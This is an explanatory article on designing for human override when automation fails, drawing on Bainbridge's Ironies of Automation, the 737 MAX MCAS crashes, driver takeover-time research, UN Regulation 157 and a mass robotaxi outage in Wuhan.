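# Designing for human override and control when automation fails or is unavailable

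## What automation leaves for people to do

Automation is the use of a machine or program, including an AI system, to do work that a person did or could do. Most automated systems still have somebody responsible for them. For example, an airliner on autopilot carries pilots, and a highly automated chemical plant has people in its control room. The operator is the person who runs or supervises the system, on the spot or from a distance. Designers often count on the operator as the fallback, which is whatever does the job or makes the situation safe when the automation cannot. Researchers have doubted this arrangement for decades. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the best-known statement of these doubts, and most later work on the subject starts from it.

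### An operator in a control room

In 2022, ordinary automatic controls already ran much of the process in a distillation tower at the ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, which purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators still adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and recover as much waste heat as possible. These details come from Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), an article sponsored by Yokogawa, which supplied the new controls. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the older controls could not find good settings for these valves, partly because the weather changed.

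ENEOS and Yokogawa trained an AI model on a simulator of the tower, then gave it control of the valves in steps. For six months the model only recommended settings, and operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. After that the model set the valves itself within fixed limits, and the operators could stop it and go back to conventional control.

During the six months the operator was *in the loop*, meaning the system could not complete an action without a person's decision. Afterwards the operator was *on the loop*, meaning the system acted by itself while a person watched and could intervene. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch, because if the person does nothing, the gate lets nothing through but the switch leaves the process running. A machine that acts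 once a person approves therefore differs in kind from one that allows a short time to veto, although an older, widely used scale of automation puts the two on neighbouring steps. One operator can be in the loop for some decisions and on the loop for others at the same time.

An *override* is an action by which a person stops, corrects or replaces what the automation is doing, and a *takeover* is the passing of control from the automation to a person. Baum and Laux point out that a person needs capacity, information and authority, as well as a switch, to override the automation well. An operator is *out of the loop* when they no longer follow the process well enough to step in, even if they can still press the stop button. *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) found no consensus in its field on exactly what the phrase means.

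### Four ways the problem reaches the operator

Suppose the model has run the valves for years, and one night it fails. What the operator faces depends a good deal on how.

The model may stop and trigger an alarm. The valves stay where they are, and the operator knows that there is a job to do, but may know very little else. In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), Barry Strauch, a retired US accident investigator, describes a Boeing 747-SP that lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the course with larger and larger corrections, and it sounded an alert and disconnected only when it reached its limit, which left the pilots no margin. The aircraft went into a spiralling dive, and they regained control only seconds before it would have hit the sea.

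Automation can also have a *silent failure*, one that it neither reports nor makes visible, so the operator has to find the problem before doing anything about it. For example, if a level sensor drifts, the automation may hold the reading on target while the real level climbs. In 2009, the autothrottle, which controls airspeed, malfunctioned on a Boeing 737 approaching Amsterdam. The pilots had selected 144 knots but did not notice as the speed fell to 107 knots, too slow to stay in the air. The plane crashed, and nine people died.

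The automation may also have no fault but meet conditions it was not built or set up for. Strauch describes a cruise ship whose captain and staff captain had entered the wrong sea state into the automatic steering and then widened its turn limit to silence the alarms. The second mate, who knew nothing of these settings, saw the ship turning too hard and took the helm, as the usual advice recommends. His corrections made the swings larger, the ship heeled to 24 degrees, and 298 of the 4,454 people on board were injured.

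Finally, the automation may be unavailable because of a network failure, maintenance or a supplier's outage. The operator has little to diagnose, but must again attend to the two valves every quarter of an hour until service returns, possibly without the screens. Bainbridge worried about operators who had learned to work from computer-generated displays and then lost them in an emergency. She passed on a suggestion to wire the most important readings directly to instruments and use software displays for the detail.

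### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge argues that designers who consider operators unreliable try to remove them by automating whatever they can. Operators keep the tasks that designers could not think how to automate, which she calls an "arbitrary collection", often with little support for doing them. Designers also make errors, which become operating problems. At Yokkaichi, controlling the two valves was one of these leftover tasks until the AI model took it over. The operator's job now is to watch the model and to take over from it.

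Taking over requires manual skill. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly. With a novice, the output swings around the target. The skill of judging how far to turn a valve, and when, fades without use, so an operator who has only monitored for years may handle the valves like a novice. Such an operator also has trouble telling whether the level is swinging because of a fault in the tower or because of clumsy control. The second mate on the cruise ship had this problem. Because takeovers happen when something is already wrong, the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than on an ordinary day.

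Usable knowledge of the process also fades, because people retrieve best what they use often, and it is hard to acquire without doing the work. Bainbridge thought that operators would understand or remember little from classroom teaching without practice. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of her day, and she reported a concern that the plants were relying on skills that later generations would not have. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly raises the worry that people who rely from the start on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, may never gain the expertise needed to step in.

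Some vendors now promise that automation can make up for operators' lack of experience. Honeywell's Experion Cognition, tried out at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi, uses AI agents to deal with abnormal situations in the control room. The announcement in Hydrocarbon Processing, *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026), presents the system as an answer to the retirement of experienced staff, since it could let less experienced operators run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. That may well be true while the agents work, but on Bainbridge's argument, these operators would be the least able to cope if the agents failed.

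Even a skilled operator needs a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. The picture consists more of predictions and decisions already worked out, such as how the level will change and which valve will soon need attention, than of raw readings. It is now called *situation awareness*, or knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. An operator who has to act within a minute of an alarm has very little information to work with.

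Bainbridge argues that operators cannot keep their picture of the system current by watching it all the time. She cites vigilance experiments from around 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Automatic alarms therefore have to do the monitoring, and someone then has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write down readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

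Working alarms don't guarantee that operators will recognise a failure either. When an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010, alarms went off in the control centre almost immediately. The operators thought a harmless break in the flow had caused them. Strauch recounts that they held to this interpretation for more than 17 hours and restarted the pumps twice in that time. They had called in supervisors, who agreed with them. Bainbridge had warned that a supervisor who does not practise will be no better placed than the operator.

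A deeper difficulty with monitoring is that the company installed the automation because it decides better than the operator, faster and on more variables, yet asks the operator to check its decisions. Nobody can check them step by step in real time. Bainbridge allows that the operator can still judge whether the results look acceptable, but human judgement that was not good enough to make a decision may not be good enough to accept or reject one. How much this matters depends on the task. An operator can easily compare a tower's level with its target, but will find it much harder to tell whether the present valve settings will cause trouble in two hours.

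Operators get practice from ordinary work in a plant with frequent alarms, but not in one that hardly ever needs them. The most successful automated systems may therefore need the most spending on operator training.

### How far the argument can be trusted

Bainbridge reasoned from process control, with examples from the flight deck, and had only a few studies to draw on. Besides the vigilance experiments, she cites comparisons of experienced and inexperienced operators, a preliminary study of job characteristics and operators' health, a conference talk, and an anecdote about a plant where the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present. She did not measure how much worse takeovers become as automation becomes more reliable, or how quickly skill fades; other researchers measured these later. Some of her evidence is mixed. One study found better control by hand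 with a single control loop, but better control with an autopilot in a busier cockpit simulator. The half-hour figure describes people staring at a source where almost nothing happens, and a control-room operator with phone calls and several units to look after is in a somewhat different position. The figure is a good reason not to rely on watching, but a poor basis for setting the length of a shift.

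The paper has been highly influential. Strauch counted 1,800 scholarly works citing it by November 2016, compared with 564 for a well-known 1980 paper on cockpit automation by Wiener and Curry. He considers the ironies unresolved and likely to remain so as long as people have to stand by for unforeseen failures. In *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) had similarly concluded that the ironies remained even though the technology had become faster and more reliable.

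Strauch's evidence comes mainly from accidents, several of which he helped to investigate, and they fit Bainbridge's descriptions closely. But because these are cases in which operators did not prevent an accident, they cannot show how often operators step in successfully or how many accidents automation has prevented. Strauch himself reports that accidents in aviation, refining and nuclear power have become rarer, which he credits to better equipment, procedures, oversight and training. In 1983, two or three major airline accidents a year were not unusual in the United States. When he wrote, the last fatal one involving a jet had been in 2013. Bainbridge's ironies can therefore hold for the failures that remain even if automated systems have become much safer overall.

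In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) find three ironies in Bainbridge: advanced systems make the operator more crucial, designers leave people the tasks they cannot automate, and people must monitor a machine installed because it does the job more reliably or cheaply. Bainbridge had defined an irony as an outcome opposite to the one expected. Hollnagel and Dekker use the word more narrowly, for a solution that enlarges the problem, and apply it to training, procedures and design as well. They argue that all of these treat the variability of human behaviour as a defect to remove, although systems mostly work because people vary what they do to fill the gaps in the design. In one study they cite, anaesthetic teams had to invent an elaborate set-up routine before each operation to make new monitoring equipment usable.

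The practical lesson for designers is to find out what operators actually do on an ordinary day before automating any of it. It is less certain that variability is an asset on balance, because Hollnagel and Dekker argue from cases and do not compare the times improvisation saved a system with the times it did harm, as it did with the second mate on the cruise ship.

### Two design responses

One response is to prepare people to rescue the system. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that is impossible, having them practice on a simulator. A crude simulator is enough to teach the basic behavior of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can present a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to cover general problem-solving strategies. She finds it ironic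 to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to think for themselves.

The other response is to build a system that can reach a *safe state*, a condition it can hold with acceptable risk, without human help. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge would have it happen automatically. Many processes do not allow this, such as an aircraft in flight, which has to be stabilised instead. Whether a person or a machine should respond then depends largely on how much time there is. If the operator has several minutes to work out what is happening, a manual response is feasible. With somewhat less time, the operator can use well-rehearsed reactions to gain time, and the machine can take the actions for which a person would be too slow. If a failure develops within seconds, a reliable automatic response is necessary, whatever it costs.

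The Yokkaichi plant uses some of both. Operators can switch the model off, and the older alarms and interlocks (devices that block dangerous actions) stay active either way. Control Global reports more than four years of operation without problems related to the model. That is good evidence about the model, but it doesn't show how well an operator who joined last year could run the two valves by hand. Bainbridge advised against building a process that can fail within seconds if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

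## Deciding whether a person can be counted on to take over

In October 2018, the nose of a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX 8 kept dropping on a flight from Bali to Jakarta, although neither pilot was pushing it down. The Los Angeles Times, citing two people familiar with the Indonesian investigation, reported that an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat worked out the problem and told the crew to cut power to the motor driving the nose down. The aircraft landed safely. The next day it developed the same fault with a different crew and crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. *KNKT confirms presence of third pilot who saved earlier Lion Air flight* (Swaragita, 2019) reports that investigators confirmed a third pilot was present but declined to describe that pilot's role, so the account of the rescue still depends on unnamed sources.

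Two pilots were at the controls on the flight that crashed, and they kept trying to counter the fault until the end. A designer who plans to use a person as the fallback therefore has to ask whether someone will be there, whether that person will know what to do, and whether there will be time to do it.

### Three flights with the same fault

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains how the fault arose. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) is already high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If a sensor showed a high angle of attack, MCAS tilted the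 stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

The pilots could stop or reverse this movement with the trim switches on their control wheels. But if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. On both Lion Air flights the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one, so MCAS kept moving the stabiliser. A pair of cutout switches could stop the movements permanently by disconnecting the stabiliser's motor, leaving the pilots to trim the aircraft by hand.

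The first Lion Air crew countered several of the movements before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain set the switches to cutout, moved them back to normal, saw the problem return almost at once, and cut the motor out again for the rest of the flight. All this took three minutes and 40 seconds, according to ThePrint. On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered each movement with the trim switches, though only partly for the last few, and never worked out what was happening.

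When Boeing designed MCAS, it assumed that pilots would recognise a failure within one second and react within three more. The crew that survived took 55 times as long, apparently with expert help. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* traces the three-second reaction figure to guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

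Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots felt the controls get heavier and saw the trim wheel turn, but Boeing did not simulate the failed sensor. On the real flights, the bad reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to find one fault among several apparent ones, and their manuals did not mention MCAS.

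Overestimating the operator can also lead designers to build a weaker machine. Because Boeing assumed that pilots would respond in time, it rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determines how much protection a design must have. A higher one would have required a more rigorous analysis that could have revealed significant problems with the design, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). One such problem was that MCAS relied on a single sensor.

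The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect on pilots of many alerts at once. The three crews who met the fault each responded differently, and none as Boeing had assumed. The board asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that a failure could produce, and to develop proper methods for checking assumptions about pilots. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that the existing methods were not very satisfactory. In a press release, the NTSB stressed that it had not analysed the pilots' actions. Indonesia's final report faulted the airline and the crew as well as Boeing.

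Regulators are still working on the alerts. The *European Plan for Aviation Safety* (2026) from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists a new task to bring alerting systems on large aeroplanes already in service as close as possible to EASA's current standard. EASA's *Regular update of CS-25* (2026) proposes revising that standard.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered an expanded flight manual procedure that described the symptoms of a bad sensor reading and instructed pilots to set the switches to cutout and leave them there. Four months later, in March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had the same kind of failure shortly after takeoff. The captain partly countered the first nose-down movement and fully countered the second. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them.

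This stopped MCAS, but the stabiliser stayed where it was, with the nose trimmed down. The pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to hold the aircraft level. The cutout had also disconnected the electric trim switches, which had been their quickest way to correct the stabiliser. The flight recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that someone had switched the motor back on. MCAS acted again five seconds later, and the aircraft dived. All 157 people on board died. The crew had found the right switches, but stopping automation does not necessarily undo what it has already done.

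### The time budget

A takeover can succeed only if

time available > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + time for the action to take effect.

Designers often forget the last of these. On flight 302, it included the time needed to return the stabiliser to a normal position, which the crew never managed to do.

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) towards a blocked lane, and it gives a *takeover request*, a signal that the driver must take control, 10 seconds before it would reach the blockage. The car is then 300 metres away. If the driver brakes fairly hard on a dry road, at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 75 metres to stop. The driver must therefore start braking within the first 225 metres, which leaves 7.5 seconds to notice, understand, decide and move a foot to the pedal. On a slippery road that allows only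 half as much braking, the car needs 150 metres to stop and the driver has 5 seconds.

The length of the warning also depends on how far ahead the car can detect the problem. If its sensors recognise a stationary obstacle at 150 metres, the longest possible warning is 5 seconds. Even on a dry road, the driver must brake within 2.5 seconds to stop in time, which is less than the average driver takes to respond.

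### How quickly drivers respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants and found a mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds. Means for individual groups ranged from 0.69 seconds to 19.79 seconds, the longest in a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Many of the experiments also compared two conditions directly, which shows more clearly what makes drivers slower or faster.

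| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Driver uses a handheld device | 1.33 s slower |
| Driver's eyes are closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower |
| Driver has a longer time budget | 1.35 s slower |
| Other traffic is present | 0.49 s slower |
| Driver can anticipate the request | 0.54 s faster |
| Driver has already taken over once in the experiment | 1.00 s faster |
| Request uses sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone | 1.41 s faster |

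The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and type of signal each come from five or fewer studies. Age made no clear difference. Drivers with a longer time budget take over more slowly, mainly because they use the extra time to do things like check the mirrors or adjust their seat. A short takeover time is therefore not always a good sign, and Zhang and colleagues advise against making it a design target.

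These times measure only how long the driver takes to first act on the controls. A common criterion is turning the steering wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way, which a driver who swerves into the next lane would also meet. In several of the experiments, drivers who had little time or were under mental strain responded quickly but hazardously, with violent braking or steering. The time budget has to be long enough for the driver to gain stable control, which happens after the first action. Results on takeover quality are much harder to pool because researchers measure it in many different ways.

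The average of 2.72 seconds is also too optimistic for a designer in two other ways. The studies generally excluded drivers who never responded from the mean. Most studies also had people take over more than once, whereas a driver on the road may get a first request after months without one. Simulators could have the opposite effect and lengthen the times, since people who know they cannot be hurt may not hurry. Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car.

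More importantly, the slowest drivers cause the crashes, and an average doesn't show how slow they are. If one request in a thousand goes unanswered and a fleet of cars issues 10,000 requests a day, ten cars a day will have nobody in control. Small experiments cannot detect a failure rate that low. Many of the pooled studies had about 20 participants, and even if all 20 take over successfully, the true failure rate could be as high as 14 per cent (at the 95 per cent confidence level).

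Earlier reviews suggested that 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver to take over and that 10 seconds is probably adequate. Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a general figure, because they cannot tell from their data how likely a crash is. They do recommend that drivers not use handheld devices if takeovers can be urgent, and that manufacturers give drivers more time with longer-range sensors or communication between vehicles. Both seem more promising than a better-designed warning sound. Deciding what the car should do if the driver still does not respond is a separate design problem.

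### How nuclear regulators credit an operator

Nuclear regulators use much the same comparison of times, but they expect the plant to back it with evidence. Under US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance, a plant that wants to count on a manual action when a digital protection system fails must show that the time available exceeds the time required, with a margin for uncertainty, and that operators can perform the action correctly and reliably. The plant first analyzes the task, then has crews carry out the action in realistic conditions. It must also make sure the result stays valid as equipment and procedures change. Until the plant has done this, it cannot count on the operator in its safety analysis.

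Boeing did some of this when it put pilots in a simulator, but it left out most of what they would see and hear in a real failure. Carmakers have a harder job than Boeing or the designers of nuclear plants. A nuclear plant has a licensed crew on duty and a simulator that closely copies its control room, while a car may have any driver, possibly a tired one who has never read the manual. It would make sense for carmakers to assume less about the person than plant designers do, but they assume a good deal more when they give a driver 10 seconds to take over.

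### An operator who was present but not ready

One night in March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator was behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene.

The NTSB's timeline of the crash shows that the car detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. When it finally identified an imminent collision, it delayed its response by one second. Uber had added this delay to avoid hard braking for false alarms, and relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies. The alarm sounded only a fraction of a second before the car hit her.

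The operator had been watching a television programme on a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of operators, and its lack of measures to keep them from becoming complacent. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

Five seconds might have been enough for a driver who was already watching the road, but an operator who depended on the alarm had practically no time. Uber's design required constant attention from a person with almost nothing to do, and Bainbridge had argued 35 years earlier that people cannot sustain this. Telling the operator to pay attention does not solve the problem. If a takeover depends on the operator's attention, the system needs a way to check that the operator is paying attention and a response for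 when they are not.

### One pilot at the controls

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot would fly an airliner alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. Each pilot would be alone for two to two and a half hours at a time. In Europe, a pilot may already nap at the controls for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover.

EASA commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace centres to study whether flying with one pilot at the controls for part or all of a flight could be as safe as flying with two throughout. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) draws on earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey and two sets of simulator experiments. It concludes that equivalent safety cannot be demonstrated in some situations.

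A lone pilot may fall ill. In a simulation study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was incapacitated. Existing sensors are less reliable than a colleague in the next seat, especially if the pilot is only partly incapacitated. A cabin crew member who looks in from time to time would probably take longer to notice. Even a healthy pilot needs the toilet every two hours or so, and would have to leave the controls or wait for someone who has just woken up.

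A lone pilot also has nobody to catch mistakes. In one experiment, a pilot handling a passenger's medical emergency made an error in choosing a diversion airport and corrected it only after the resting pilot returned. The researchers found no technology or procedure that could fully replace this kind of cross-check.

The sleeping pilot is the fallback if something goes wrong, but earlier research suggests that people can remain impaired for up to 35 minutes after waking. Pilots in the experiments thought it unrealistic to wait out a fixed recovery period during an emergency, particularly if the captain was the one waking up. But people are poor judges of their own alertness, so a pilot who feels ready may not be. The pilot also needs a briefing on what happened while they were asleep, and crews reported difficulty working as a team again after an interrupted rest.

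Some results were more favourable. In the simulator, sleepiness after waking had no measurable effect on performance, and crews handled an engine fire as well as they did in normal operations. These experiments had few participants, so they are weak evidence that the problem is small. The manufacturers had also not given the researchers details of the systems they plan to build. The study therefore shows that nobody has yet made the case for a single pilot in the cruise, but it doesn't rule out that someone could.

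For now, EASA requires two pilots at the controls of all commercial jets and of any airliner with more than nine passenger seats. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that the agency has moved its decision on the proposal from 2027 to 2030. According to *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (AIN, 2025), the agency wants more research and new cockpit technology before it recommends going ahead.

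Unions remain firmly opposed. In December 2026, the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined a pilots' campaign against the idea, as announced in its *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. The unions have jobs at stake as well as safety, but their point that a second pilot can take over from an incapacitated one agrees with the European study. The United States has become stricter about much smaller aircraft. In September 2026, the FAA ended a 40-year-old exemption that let a single pilot fly about 1,250 Cessna business jets, according to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026).

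### When to credit a person as the fallback

A designer should decide this separately for each failure, because the same operator may have an hour to deal with one and two seconds to deal with another. It is reasonable to credit a person with handling a failure if all of the following are true:

1. A qualified person is at the controls, or can reach them within the time budget, and the system can detect when that person is absent, asleep or busy with something else.
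2. People like the real operators have chosen the right action in tests that reproduced the whole failure, with all its alarms, and did not tell them what was coming. They also need to keep the skill to do it.
3. In the worst conditions in which the system will run, the time available is longer than slow operators needed to bring the situation under stable control. Anyone in the tests who never responded counts as a failure.

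The number of tests should depend on how bad the outcome of a failed takeover would be. Twenty successful takeovers may be enough if a failure would only spoil a batch of product, but they are far too few if a failure would kill someone.

If any of these conditions does not hold, or nobody knows whether it does, the designer should rate the hazard as if no one will act. MCAS would have failed the second and third conditions, and Boeing could hardly have let a system with that rating depend on a single sensor. A pilot asleep during cruise might count as the fallback for a fault that leaves an hour to respond, if someone or something reliably wakes them, but not for one that needs a decision in five minutes.

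## Choosing what the system does when nobody takes over

When nobody answers a takeover request, the system still does something, whether or not a designer chose it. Uber's test car in Arizona kept going because its software left emergencies to an operator who was not watching the road. It is better to decide first what the system will do if no one responds, and to treat any human intervention as an improvement on that.

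If nobody takes over, the system should by default bring itself to a safe state and stay there. For automated vehicles, this state is usually called a *minimal risk condition*, and a typical example is a car parked on the shoulder with its hazard lights on. The car gets there by performing a *minimum-risk manoeuvre*, but it can perform the manoeuvre flawlessly and still end up somewhere dangerous.

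### Five possible defaults

| Default | Example | Suitable if | Goes wrong if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | A machine tool cuts its motor | The machine stops quickly and harms nobody while stopped | Something may run into it, or the process has to keep going |
| Slow down | A car reduces speed in fog | Lower speed makes harm less likely or less severe | The slow vehicle becomes an obstacle |
| Hold | Valves stay in their last position | Conditions change slowly | Conditions drift away from the held setting |
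| Continue with reduced function | A car keeps to its lane but no longer overtakes | The fault affects only a known part | The damage is wider than the system can detect |
| Hand over to a simpler, independent system | A chemical plant returns to conventional control | The simpler system works without the failed part | Both rely on the same sensor or power supply |

The choice depends mainly on how fast harm develops, whether stopping is dangerous, and how long the safe state can last. The system often needs several fallbacks in sequence. At the Yokkaichi plant, operators used to adjust the two valves about every 15 minutes, so leaving them unadjusted is probably tolerable for roughly that long. After that, the older controls or a person must take over, and if neither can, the plant has to shut down.

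The same fault can call for different defaults in different vehicles. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, a definition from the British standards body, gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder and brake gently. A slow city shuttle might halt at once if its forward lidar (a laser distance sensor) is damaged. The shuttle can no longer detect what is ahead, and at low speed it can stop almost immediately.

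Stopping can also leave most of the danger in place. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but their fuel went on producing heat, so they were safe only as long as the cooling worked. The tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three cores melted.

### How long the system can wait for a person

The time budget for a takeover has a counterpart for the machine:

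longest wait = time until harm − time the automatic response needs − safety margin.

Suppose a tank will overflow 12 minutes after a valve sticks, and an automatic shutdown takes 2 minutes to stop the flow. With a 3-minute margin, the operator has 7 minutes to deal with the problem, and then the shutdown starts whether or not anyone has answered. If the tank would overflow in 3 minutes, the shutdown must start at once.

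If the tank would overflow in 90 seconds, even an immediate shutdown comes too late. If that overflow would be unacceptable, Bainbridge's advice is not to build the plant without a fast enough automatic response. The designer could still find a faster valve or fit a larger tank, but adding an operator would not help.

The more often a system needs its automatic response, the more reliable that response has to be. If a plant needs its automatic shutdown ten times a year and the shutdown fails once in 1,000 attempts, the plant can expect one failure a century. A thousand such plants can expect a total of ten failures a year.

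The default also has to work without whatever has just failed. In train air brakes, for example, air pressure holds the brakes off. If a hose bursts, the pressure drops and the brakes come on without needing a computer, a power supply or a driver.

### Regulation 157 step by step

United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out a default for silence in unusual detail. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car, accelerate and brake at up to 130 km/h. They may operate only on roads that pedestrians and cyclists cannot use and that have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. These are the timings in the version in force since January 2023:

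1. **Checking the driver.** The car must have seen at least two signs in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. If it has not, it gives a warning, and if the warning goes on for 15 seconds it must issue a takeover request. It also issues one if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.
2. **Takeover request.** After a failure or an unexpected event, the request comes as soon as the car detects the problem. For something known in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must come early enough for the car to stop beforehand if the driver does nothing. The driver gets a visual signal together with a sound or vibration, and any film on the car's own screen stops. The car keeps driving.
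3. **Escalation.** Within 4 seconds of the start of the request, the warning must become stronger and include vibration.
4. **Minimum-risk manoeuvre.** If the driver still has not taken over, the car starts the manoeuvre, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the request began. A severe failure of the car or the system allows it to start at once.
5. **Stopping.** The car turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It may brake harder for a moment to rouse the driver.
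6. **Staying stopped.** The system switches itself off and the hazard lights stay on. The car must not move again without manual input, and the driver cannot reactivate the system until the engine has been restarted.

At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in the 10 seconds between the takeover request and the manoeuvre. Braking at the normal limit takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres, so the car stops about 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre after the request. At 60 km/h, it stops after about 14 seconds and 200 metres. These are close to the shortest times and distances the rule allows without a severe failure, because the car must wait at least 10 seconds and may brake more gently.

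A car's sensors usually cannot detect an obstacle half a kilometre away, so this sequence cannot protect anyone from a sudden obstacle. For that, the regulation separately requires the system to be able to stop by itself for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, and to brake or swerve in an emergency even during a takeover request. The regulation therefore does not depend on the driver to prevent a crash within 10 seconds. The driver's response mainly keeps the car from stopping on the motorway.

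The design still assumes that enough of the sensors, brakes and steering will work after the fault to stop the car under control, and that drivers behind will see it in time. If the driver is ill, it can do little beyond stopping the car. A system that works only up to 60 km/h may stop in its lane, while a faster one must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, for instance to reach the hard shoulder.

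### A hundred stopped cars in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan and could not move. Police started receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a video in which a traffic police officer said at least 100 vehicles were affected.

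The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police. Local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours. Police attributed the outage to a "system failure" and said nobody was injured. In their first statements, they did not say whether the cars had made a planned stop or had lost the ability to drive.

Stopping seems a far worse default for a hundred cars than for one. If a single car stops in its lane, other traffic can usually get round it, and the company can send someone to fetch it. When a hundred stop together, they block one another's way out, and the recovery crew has to reach all of them. A risk assessment that treats each breakdown as a separate event will miss this, so fleet operators should also work out what happens if every vehicle falls back on its default in the same minute, and how long the last passenger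 would wait.

China's government responded a few weeks later by suspending new autonomous driving permits nationwide, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). The suspension prevented companies from enlarging their fleets, starting new tests or expanding to more cities.

### Whether stopping in the lane is good enough

Law professor Bryant Walker Smith argued in a 2022 essay for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that there should be a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He was criticizing J3016, the engineering body SAE's document defining the levels of driving automation. Level 3 automation may need a person to take over, while level 4 automation must reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

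J3016 lets the minimal risk condition vary with the type and extent of the failure. Smith objects that if the condition is just the best a given system can manage, every system always achieves it. A car that can only stop in its own lane would count as level 4 as long as it reliably stopped, and no system would be classed as level 3.

He would distinguish the *attainable* condition, which is the best the car can reach given all its faults, including those in its automation, from the *expected* condition, which is what working automation could reach in the same vehicle on the same road. The minimum requirement applies to the expected condition, so the car should stop outside any active traffic lane unless the surroundings or the state of the rest of the vehicle prevent it.

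If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic or a blizzard blocks a narrow road, no driver could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane meets the expectation. But if hitting a deer destroys the sensors, the car may have to stop in its lane only because it can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. On Smith's account, the automation has then failed, even if it did the best it could.

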